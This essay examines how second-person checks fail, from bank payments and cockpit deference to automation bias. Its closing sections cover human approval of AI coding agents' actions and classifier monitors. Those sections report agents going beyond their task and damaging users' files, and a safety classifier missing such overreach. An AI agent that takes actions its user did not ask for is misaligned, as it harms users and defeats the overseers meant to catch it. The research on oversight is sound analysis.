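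### Working out the answer first

The simplest remedy for priming is to hide the maker's answer. A payment system could show the approver the original invoice and an empty box for the amount, and release the money only if the approver's entry matches the maker's. Zhao and colleagues suggest similar software for hospitals, which would let each nurse enter a calculation separately and flag any difference.

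Requiring the approver to type the amount independently would very probably have stopped the $81 trillion credit. An approver can approve $81 trillion without reading it, but is unlikely to type it by accident when the instruction says $280. The requirement also prevents people from approving a payment without looking at the invoice, because they wouldn't know what to type. It would not have prevented Citibank's error in the Revlon case, where all three people would have filled in the form the same wrong way.

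The drawback is time. Nurses in the British study avoided recalculating doses even when the rules required it, and approvers under pressure will look for shortcuts, such as asking the maker for the number. Software can block some of these, but it probably can't stop an approver from calling across the office to ask.

### Checking less often

A company that can't give every action a real second check can reserve it for those that could do the most harm. Zhao and colleagues recommend this for hospitals. A cancer centre in Singapore tried it after its managers worried that double-checking had become a "ritualistic chant". After it stopped requiring the check, staff reported four errors in a year, compared with between six and eight previously. These numbers are too small to prove much, and they include only errors that someone noticed and reported.

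Checking only the riskiest actions also makes faults more common among those checked. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 payments are bad, and 80 of those are among the 10,000 riskiest. If approvers check everything, one payment in 1,000 is bad. If they check only the riskiest 10,000, one in 125 is bad, and they can spend ten times as long on each. They will miss the other 20 bad payments. If they used to catch half of all bad payments, they now need to catch 63% of the bad ones they see to catch as many. That seems achievable with ten times as long to look at each payment.

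Reserving the second check for risky actions works only if someone can tell which actions are risky. The crews at Minot skipped their checks because they thought the load was harmless. Thieves can also learn the payment threshold and stay below it, so a company should still check some smaller payments at random.

### Planting faults

Most organizations don't know what share of bad actions their approvers catch, because they learn only about the ones that someone eventually notices. Airports can find out with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then shows the screener whether they spotted the fake. A bank could do the same with false invoices, as long as the system blocks payment on any that an approver lets through.

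The test needs a fair number of planted faults. If an approver catches all 20 planted invoices, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 planted invoices without a miss. The fakes should also vary and resemble real frauds, because people who get good at spotting one kind may still miss others. If approvers know a test is on that week, it will measure how they behave during tests rather than how they usually check invoices.

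It is less clear whether planted faults also make people better at catching real ones. Of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised the number of false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases did not detect more cancers than screening with a second reader. A bank might still prefer test cases if they cost less than a second reader.

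A company can also plant only so many fake bad payments. If ten payments in 10,000 are bad, it takes about 91 fakes to bring the rate up to 1%, and people in Wolfe's experiment still missed 30% of targets at that rate. They missed only 7% when the rate was 50%, but reaching that would take 9,980 fakes and nearly double the reviewers' work. Short bursts of practice are more realistic than a constant supply of fakes.

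Planted faults can also be used to measure how much two approvers' failures depend on each other, which the dependence formulas leave to an analyst's judgment. Suppose a bank shows the same 200 fakes to two approvers separately, and each misses 20. If their failures were independent, about two fakes would get past both. If eight do, the second approver missed 40% of the fakes that the first missed, rather than the 10% expected under independence. On Swain and Guttmann's scale, that is between moderate and high dependence.

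## Deference: when the second person will not object

Even after spotting a mistake, an approver finds it harder to reject a real invoice that the finance director has just signed than a fake one planted as a test, because rejecting the fake offends nobody.

For an objection to work, the second person must notice the error, judge it serious enough to mention, and speak in a way that makes the other person act. Deference can prevent either of the last two steps. The record usually looks the same whether the second person missed the error or saw it and kept quiet, so it is often hard to tell afterwards which step failed. Some of the best evidence comes from cockpits, because voice recorders preserve what the crew said.

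### Thirty-seven airline accidents

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 for which the NTSB had held the crew at least partly responsible. It lists 302 errors, of which 232 were mistakes in flying the aircraft or running the flight and 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and 53 of the 70 let through an error that the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

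The study can't measure how often crews catch each other's errors, because it includes only flights that went badly wrong. If a copilot speaks up in time, there is usually no accident, so the flight isn't included.

The study also can't distinguish deliberate silence from inattention. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator about the study, explains that errors of perception or reasoning rarely leave a trace in the wreckage. Investigators could establish that a first officer (the copilot) had said nothing about a low approach, but not whether he or she had seen that it was low.

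First officers made 54 of the 70 monitoring failures, flight engineers made six, and captains made the other ten. Captains have nobody in the cockpit to defer to. If all ten of their failures happened on the seven flights where the first officer was flying, captains averaged 1.4 per flight, not far below the 1.8 for first officers on the 30 flights where the captain was flying. Many of the monitoring failures may therefore have had nothing to do with rank.

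### Why more accidents happened with the captain flying

Captains and first officers usually take turns, so each flies about half of all flights. But the captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, or 81%. If the two fly equally often, such accidents were about 4.3 times as frequent (30 versus 7) when the captain was flying.

One explanation is that first officers are reluctant to correct captains, while a captain who is monitoring can correct a first officer freely. But captains also do most of the taxiing and often keep the bad-weather flights. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which weather, a taxiing error or a captain's takeover might have affected who was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15, so the imbalance grew. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. With so few accidents, though, the true ratio of captain-flown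 to first-officer-flown accidents could be anywhere from about 1.5 to nearly 60.

Even a real difference would not prove deference. A captain who is flying has less attention for decisions. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying the aircraft. More than half of the first officers in the accidents were in their first year in the job, and some may not have recognized the captain's mistakes. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

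Many of the crews were also newly paired. Where records allowed a count, 11 of 15 crews were on their first day together and 7 of 16 were on their first flight together. Figures from four airlines suggested that only 3% to 11% of flights would normally have a newly paired crew. In another NASA simulator study, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not.

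Some banks rotate staff or pair them at random to prevent collusion, but strangers may also be slower to question each other.

### Why a missing action is harder to challenge

The NTSB sorted the 232 original mistakes by type and noted which ones another crew member failed to challenge. The last column divides one count by the other.

| Type of mistake | Total | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
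| Flying to the wrong height, speed or course | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decision, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Navigation | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Communication | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedure, such as a missed checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |
| Operating the aircraft's systems | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| Dividing up the work | 11 | 0 | 0% |

The true shares may be higher, because investigators sometimes lacked the evidence to record a failure to challenge and counted some groups of similar mistakes only once. Still, tactical decisions went unchallenged far more often than procedural slips. A first officer who points out a missed checklist is obviously right, but one who questions whether the captain should still be trying to land is disputing the captain's judgment and may be wrong.

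Many of the unchallenged decisions were failures to act, such as not abandoning a landing when the captain should have. These are harder to challenge than a wrong turn, which is visible and happens at a particular moment. As the captain continues the landing, every second looks much like the one before, so the first officer has no obvious moment to object and can always hope that the captain is about to abandon the landing anyway.

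The NTSB's counts support this explanation for decisions but not for mistakes in general. Across all types, 32% of failures to act went unchallenged, against 28% of wrong acts, which is hardly a difference. Among the 51 tactical decisions, at least 61% of the failures to act went unchallenged and at most 44% of the wrong acts did. (The study doesn't give the exact split, but its other figures set these limits.)

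Airlines try to make it obvious when to object by setting heights, such as 500 feet above the ground, at which the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration must be within stated limits. If they aren't, the crew should break off the landing. This makes it easier for the first officer to object, because he or she only has to point out that a number is outside its limit, but the first officer still has to speak up. Captains in the study failed to break off a landing 16 times, and eight of those approaches were already outside such limits.

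### Captains who pretended to be incapacitated

Simulators let researchers create an error that the second pilot ought to correct. Foushee's *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* describes an experiment that Harper, Kidera and Cullen ran at a major airline around 1970. At a set point on the final approach, in poor weather and visibility, captains feigned a subtle incapacitation and gradually stopped flying properly. In about a quarter of the trials, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over.

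Foushee takes the result as evidence that first officers are reluctant to take control from captains. Some of the crashes may instead have happened because the first officer noticed the problem too late. The Flight Safety Foundation's *In-flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (2005) reports that first officers took an average of 1.5 minutes to detect the problem. An airliner on final approach typically descends about 700 feet a minute, so it would lose more than 1,000 feet in that time. Some crews that crashed in the simulator also said they would never let that happen in a real aircraft. They may have been right, because first officers have more reason to risk offending a captain when lives are in danger.

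Chapman, the medical director of a British airline, later analysed a much larger set of simulator exercises. The flying pilot again became subtly incapacitated at a critical moment, but the crews knew this would happen at some point.

| Study | Exercises | Ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Harper and colleagues | Number not given | About 25% |
| Chapman, with a major system failure as well | 500 | 8 (1.6%) |
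| Chapman, incapacitation alone | 800 | 2 (0.25%) |

The crash rate was about 100 times as high in the earlier study as in Chapman's simpler exercises. Forewarning probably explains much of the gap. A first officer who expects the captain to fail doesn't have to wonder whether the captain's strange flying is deliberate, and can take the controls without giving offense because everyone knows it is part of the exercise. But the studies also used different crews and tests, and airlines had begun training pilots for incapacitation in the meantime.

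Medical regulators rely on numbers like these to decide which pilots may fly. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the medical manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), assumes that 10% of a flight is critical and that one incapacitation in 100 during that time leads to a fatal crash. A second pilot therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 10 × 100, or 1,000. If first officers failed as often as they did in Harper's experiment, the factor would be only 10 × 4, or 40.

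A review in the Flight Safety Foundation's journal found 39 cases of incapacitation on American airlines from 1993 to 1998, in which a pilot could no longer do anything useful. None caused an accident. Another 11 cases of impairment, in which the pilot could still do some of the job, led to two accidents, neither fatal. In one, the pilot's contact lenses distorted the view of the runway, and in the other the crew was tired. Two accidents are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that the other pilot would find it harder to take over from someone who is still flying, but badly, than from someone who has collapsed.

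Foushee describes a real crash that resembles Harper's experiment. In 1979 the captain of a commuter flight in the north-eastern United States apparently became incapacitated, and the first officer did not take control. The captain was a gruff company vice-president who often didn't acknowledge what colleagues said in the cockpit, so his silence may not have seemed unusual. The first officer was a new hire on probation, and he had reason to fear for his job if he took the controls and the captain turned out to be well.

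### Tenerife and the Potomac

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its takeoff in fog at Los Rodeos airport on Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people, making it the deadliest accident in aviation history.

The KLM captain headed the airline's 747 training. His first officer had only 95 hours on the 747, and the captain had tested him for his qualification on it about two months earlier. According to the Spanish investigators, the captain first began to move off before the crew had any clearance. When the first officer told him so, the captain stopped and had him ask for it, so this objection got through all three steps.

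The tower then gave the crew their route but not permission to take off. The captain started the takeoff while the first officer was still reading the route back. The first officer ended with an ambiguous phrase to the effect that they were at takeoff, and did not tell the captain to stop. We can't tell from the recording whether he thought they now had permission or was unwilling to correct the same man twice in about a minute.

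The flight engineer made the last attempt to intervene. He had heard Pan Am promise to report when it was clear of the runway, and he asked whether it was clear yet. The captain didn't catch the question, so the engineer asked again. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and neither colleague objected further. The planes collided about 13 seconds later. The Spanish report suggests that the captain's great prestige may have made it hard for his colleagues to imagine him making such a mistake.

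That explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about what two dead men were thinking. Dutch investigators put more weight on misunderstandings between the tower and the crews. Two radio messages had overlapped, so the KLM crew heard a whistle over the words that would have warned them most clearly. Deference seems most likely in the engineer's case, because he had noticed the danger and raised it twice. But he put it as a question, which is easier to dismiss with a confident answer than an order to stop.

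On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington in a snowstorm, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. Ice had blocked a sensor, so the instruments showed more engine power than the aircraft had. During the takeoff run, the first officer said several times that something wasn't right. The captain told him it was, and the first officer wavered and said maybe it was. Foushee reports that the NTSB concluded that the captain did not react to these repeated, subtle warnings, and that the first officer's lack of assertiveness may have contributed to the crash.

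In this case the first officer was flying. He had noticed the problem and mentioned it, but the decision to abandon the takeoff was the captain's. The accident is therefore among the minority in the 1994 study that happened with the first officer flying, which shows how poorly that statistic measures deference.

### Teaching people to object

Airlines responded to such accidents with crew resource management, or CRM, beginning in the early 1980s. CRM trains crews to share information, divide up work and question each other's decisions. This includes teaching first officers to raise objections and captains to invite them.

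One of its techniques is graded assertiveness, an escalation much like the FAA's three stages for monitoring pilots. A common version has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. The probe is a question, such as whether the captain is happy with the speed.

The ladder is meant to keep people from stopping at a hint. Foushee describes a jet that slid off the end of a runway after approaching about 60 knots too fast. The first officer evidently knew about the speed, but only commented that there might be a tailwind. But climbing the ladder takes time. At Tenerife the engineer had about 13 seconds left after the captain's answer, so he would have had to skip to the top.

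The two-challenge rule sets the point at which the second pilot should stop talking and prepare to take over. Under ICAO's version, which *Flight Crew Incapacitation* calls the "two communication" rule, crew members should suspect incapacitation if a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two remarks. One remark is enough if the aircraft is already well off its proper path or the crew is departing significantly from procedure. The rule makes a takeover less insulting, because the first officer is following a rule about illness rather than accusing the captain of incompetence.

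The rule works best when the captain does not answer. According to the manual, the hardest case is a captain who is confused or obstinate but physically well and still talking. The Air Florida captain answered his first officer, but his answers were wrong. To apply the rule, the first officer would have had to decide that the answers were inappropriate, and he was unsure of that.

Airlines can also hold first officers accountable for staying silent. Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, quotes an American Airlines rule that had then been in force for more than 25 years. First officers had to tell the captain whenever they thought the aircraft was in danger, and the airline held them responsible for doing so no matter how often the captain ignored them. The captain could reject the advice but was not allowed to forbid it. Besco, a retired captain, thought this backing from the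 airline was essential, because copilots who fear reprisals will stop giving advice. He also complained that there was no universally accepted way for a copilot to take over, whereas everyone understood a captain who said "I've got it".

### Whether the training works

The evidence that CRM changes behavior is fairly good. A 2008 meta-analysis by O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. But people who know an instructor is watching may challenge each other more than they would on an ordinary flight. The NTSB also cites research by NASA and the aviation regulator showing that improved attitudes tend to fade without regular practice.

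The NTSB wanted first officers to practise pointing out real mistakes. Because a good captain may fly a whole simulator session without making one, the NTSB suggested telling the flying pilot to make an error on purpose. This is like planting a false invoice for an approver to catch, except that the first officer has to tell a captain about the error face to face.

It is much harder to show that CRM prevents accidents. Between 1978 and 1990, American airlines had 29 fatal accidents in which the NTSB cited crew error, or 2.2 a year. If training cut this rate by a quarter and nothing else changed, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement would require about a century of records from before the training and another century from after it. Even if training halved the rate, it would take about 20 years on each side. Over periods that long, aircraft, warning systems and air traffic control also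 change.

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines how crews talked before crashes, using 172 cockpit transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants marked every remark that raised a hazard and noted whether the others acted on it, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

Someone raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents. Failure to speak up could still have contributed to the crashes, because the count includes remarks by captains, vague hints and warnings that came seconds too late. A first officer who said nothing for ten minutes and then shouted just before impact would count as having spoken up. The result does show that total silence is rare, and that programs that only urge people to say something set too low a goal.

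Crews also often responded well to warnings. In 82 accidents every recorded response was favorable, while in 33 the crew repeatedly dismissed warnings. Crews that listened poorly also raised fewer hazards afterwards, which is consistent with people giving up after being ignored.

Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains, and listened better after crew resource management (CRM) began. Both findings are plausible, but the paper reports them as highly significant even though the test values are too small to be significant at the sample sizes given. This may be only a printing error, but until someone corrects it, the findings are weak support for CRM.

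The share of remarks that raised a hazard fell after CRM training began, though the researchers had expected it to rise. They suggest that crews who listen the first time don't need a second warning, or that flights where speaking up worked didn't end in accidents and so weren't in the sample. Either could be true, but a sample made up only of accidents can't show how many the training prevented.

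### Questions about two traders

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had made unauthorized bets of about €50 billion on European shares. He had entered fictitious trades that appeared to cancel out the risk. Closing the bets cost the bank €4.9 billion.

The bank's internal inspectors later counted more than 70 alerts about Kerviel's trading from 2006 onwards. They found that control staff had generally followed their procedures, which meant asking him about an anomaly and recording his explanation. The staff didn't check whether the explanation was true, even when it was hard to believe. Some alerts reached more senior people, who didn't react.

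In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to Société Générale with questions about Jérôme Kerviel's trading. An outside check like this can defeat collusion, but the bank's compliance staff based their reply on what Kerviel told them.

Kerviel's scheme collapsed when the bank contacted the institution listed as the other party to some of his trades, and the institution didn't recognize them. The bank could have made that call much earlier. Kerviel has said that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. The French courts convicted him, though an appeal court later sharply reduced the damages he owed because the bank's controls had been so poor.

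The Swiss bank UBS lost about $2.3 billion in a similar way. Kweku Adoboli, a trader in London, exceeded his limits and hid the risk behind fictitious trades until September 2011. He confessed by email after an accountant at the bank pressed him about the trades. Britain's Financial Services Authority fined UBS £29.7 million in 2012 and published its findings.

The regulator found that the operations staff who supported Adoboli's desk saw their main job as helping the traders work efficiently and did not challenge them enough. When the desk asked them to suspend $1.6 billion of entries in its profit and loss account, they agreed without questioning the request or escalating it. Supervisors let the desk break its risk limits without disciplining anyone. The bank also did not properly investigate why the desk's profits had risen so much, though the desk's reported end-of-day positions could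 not explain the rise.

At both banks, somebody usually noticed an anomaly and often thought it worth a question, but they dropped the matter once the trader answered.

### Rank, expertise or profit

Rank is the usual explanation for this kind of silence, and there is some evidence for it. Noort and colleagues compared airlines by their home country's score for power distance, the degree to which people accept that power is unequal. Where the score was 50 points higher, about half the scale, junior crew were roughly 1.5 times less likely to raise a hazard, while captains raised more hazards. Nationality is a crude measure of what happens between two pilots, but these opposite effects on captains and juniors are what we would expect if rank explains the silence.

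Rank is a poor explanation for the deference at the banks. Kerviel was a junior trader, and the people who questioned him did not report to him. There was an informal hierarchy, in which traders had more prestige than the staff who processed their trades, but that prestige comes largely from the belief that traders understand the business better and bring in the money.

Rank also doesn't explain why first officers and engineers let some mistakes pass much more than others. A captain is just as senior when he misses a checklist as when he continues a bad approach, yet they left at least 55% of tactical mistakes unchallenged, compared with 15% of procedural ones. The second person can be surer that a checklist was missed than that an approach is bad. A copilot quoted by Foushee held back when his captain climbed through the assigned altitude, although he found this captain very approachable.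 He blamed a habit, common among copilots, of double-checking everything before saying anything to the captain.

Profit gave managers at UBS, as it had at Barings, a reason not to look too closely at a desk that was doing well. But it can't explain the cockpit cases, where everyone who stayed silent was risking their own life. It is also a weak explanation for the clerks and accountants, who gained much less from a trader's success than the trader's managers did.

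Perceived expertise fits the widest range of these cases. The KLM crew, the Air Florida first officer and the staff who questioned Kerviel all had some reason to think something was wrong, but each faced someone who seemed to know better and gave a confident answer. Rank makes such an answer harder to dispute, and profit makes people less eager to dispute it. This judgment rests on a handful of disasters, and in most cockpits the captain has more rank and more experience, so nobody can fully separate the effects of rank and expertise. An experiment could separate them by pairing experienced first officers with newly promoted captains and planting the same errors for them as for ordinary crews.

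If expertise is the main problem, giving people a way to check what they are told will help more than encouraging them to be braver. A clerk who doubts a trader's explanation may never understand the trade well enough to win the argument, but can still phone the other bank and ask whether the trade exists. This works only if the clerk has the authority to call without the trader's permission and the payment waits until the other bank answers.

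## When a person is paired with an automated monitor

People can defer to a machine, as they do to a trader, because it seems to know more than they do. They can also rely on it to keep watch, as they might rely on a trusted colleague. Psychologists call both habits automation bias, meaning that people rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two errors that automation bias usually leads to. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it. For example, in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice, sometimes despite contrary evidence in plain view.

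### Students with an unreliable aid

In *Automation*, a 1998 report for NASA, Skitka measured how common these errors are. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for six others.

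| Share of events handled correctly | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The 88 events on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| The six events the aid missed | 59% | 97% |
| The six events with a wrong instruction | 35% | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 events | 89% | 84% |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid missed, so they caught 59%. Skitka's discussion section gives 65%, but only 59% is consistent with their overall score. On these six events any button press counted, even the wrong one, which may be why the unaided students did better on them than on the ordinary 88.

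The aid improved the overall score because it was usually right. If the same rates held for a worse aid, that aid would stop improving the score once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all events as equally important. If the six events the aid missed had been engine fires, few people would accept a fall from 97% to 59% on those events in exchange for better handling of routine events.

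Overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain the errors very well, since the students guessed that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This resembles social loafing, with the aid in place of a colleague.

Skitka's second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, all using the same kind of aid, to test whether a second person would reduce errors. She found no reliable difference. Across both groups, students averaged 1.85 of six possible omission errors and 3.25 of six possible commission errors.

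Students working alone missed an average of 1.85 of the six events, or 31%. If both members of a pair watched as well as a lone student and failed independently, both would miss an event less than 10% of the time, and pairs would average about 0.6 omission errors. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected an improvement of that size, though it could have missed a smaller one. The co-pilots also had a page of multiplication problems to do, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second person with nothing else to do might have helped more.

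Skitka also varied the training. Students who heard about the two errors and how to avoid them made an average of 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The warning cut these errors by a third, but warned students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Telling students they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen.

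None of this reduced omission errors. A person can check a wrong instruction when it arrives, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid misses an event. First officers face a similar difficulty when a captain fails to break off a landing.

The participants were students earning course credit, and nobody could get hurt. A companion study at NASA put professional pilots in two-person crews and found the same kinds of error. It had no pilots working alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concludes that automation bias affects novices, experts and teams, and that training and instructions can't prevent it, though Skitka's results suggest that training can reduce one kind of error.

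### Doctors who see an AI's answer

The aids in those experiments gave short commands. Current AI models write fluent explanations and can cite sources, which gives the reader more to check but also makes a wrong answer more persuasive.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors first answered alone, whereas the nurses in Sydney almost never worked out an answer before seeing another. Then the doctors saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

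The published counts also give a rough measure of how well the doctors checked the AI. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 44 of those 92, or 48%, the doctor had also been wrong without help. When the AI was right, the doctors' error rate without help was 27%, so the two tended to fail on the same questions. In the other 48 cases, the doctor began with the right answer but gave it up 17 times. After seeing the AI's wrong answers, the doctors were wrong 66% of the time.

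The AI alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, more than the doctors got right with its help. They avoided 31 of its mistakes but ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when it was right. This doesn't show that clinics should remove the doctors, because the questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data. On open-ended questions about newer cases, the same family of models scored only 62% with the same search tool, although the two formats aren't directly comparable.

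Citations seem to have made the AI's wrong answers more persuasive. Doctors kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The AI had selected the sources as well as the answer, so they gave less independent support than they appeared to, much like the screenshots Wirecard supplied to its auditors. But Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so doctors who were already persuaded by the answer may have been more inclined to see support in the sources.

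In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, another 2026 experiment, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI aid was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. That gap probably overstates the harm from the bad advice, because the cases an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, as they were in dermatology.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish these specialists' notes from those of specialists who received no assessment, and it did little better than chance. The specialists evidently weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

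### People who approve an agent's actions

This job is especially repetitive for people who supervise AI coding agents. An agent proposes a command, such as deleting a folder or sending a file to a server, and the person has to allow or refuse it, often dozens of times a day.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

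The approval rate can't establish that by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad. A careful user refuses nine of the bad ones and, out of caution, 21 good ones. A careless user refuses 30 requests at random, which stops 0.3 bad ones on average. Both users approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

OpenAI's automated reviewer shows that a reviewer can approve most requests and still check them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that it approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI staff had approved and refused 90.3% of artificial requests in which the agent went dangerously beyond its task. A person with the same record, judged only by approval rate, could be mistaken for someone who approves requests without reading them.

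Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, which suggests that people do read some of what they are asked to approve. But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different one, so the two rejection rates measure different things.

Planted faults give better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The company's classifier, a program that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 89% of the same commands.

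| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Their failures were therefore somewhat linked, even though neither had access to the other's verdict. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the testers alone.

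Anthropic ran this study to support a product decision. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people probably care more about a command that could delete their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely cause, but testers who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

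Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those in which users approved each action included serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose between the two modes themselves and may use them for different work.

The classifier looked worse on a small set of real mistakes. Anthropic's engineers collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. In the cases it missed, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic called the classifier arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been carefully reviewing every action, and still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes.

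### When people do refuse

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set and seven went beyond them. Those who decided on every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and stopped 59.7% of the others.

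The overreach people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Most people allowed it, and it would probably have done little harm. Excluding that call, people stopped about 68% of the overreaches.

Several differences from Anthropic's test could explain the higher catch rate. In Yan's study, seven of 18 actions were out of bounds, so participants often had reason to say no, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a session. Given the prevalence effect, we would expect people to catch a larger share of violations when violations are more common. Yan's participants also had only 18 decisions to make, and each request described the action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount of money.

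Many real requests are much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command that didn't reveal what it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. The analysis covers only cases where damage occurred, so it can't show how often unclear requests or automatic approval lead to damage.

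Letting people set rules in advance may not make them approve less overreach. Yan gave a second group four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and asked them to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who had set no rules. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

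Users of coding agents seem to supervise differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports, from an Anthropic study, that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. They had moved away from approving each action beforehand, as a bank's checker does, and towards watching and stepping in, as a monitoring pilot does. This works when the user can undo the agent's mistakes. Interviews with programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that they already care whether an action is reversible, but watch less closely when tired or short of time.

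### A pairing that worked: mammography in Sweden

Many countries have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could take over part of the second reader's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual double reading.

The AI scored each woman's mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists saw the AI's findings as they read.

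Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening or within two years. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarized in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

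| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. It succeeded, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline is the best estimate, but it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that screening found a larger share of cancers is stronger. The reading workload fell by 44%, which means only about one examination in eight still needed a second radiologist.

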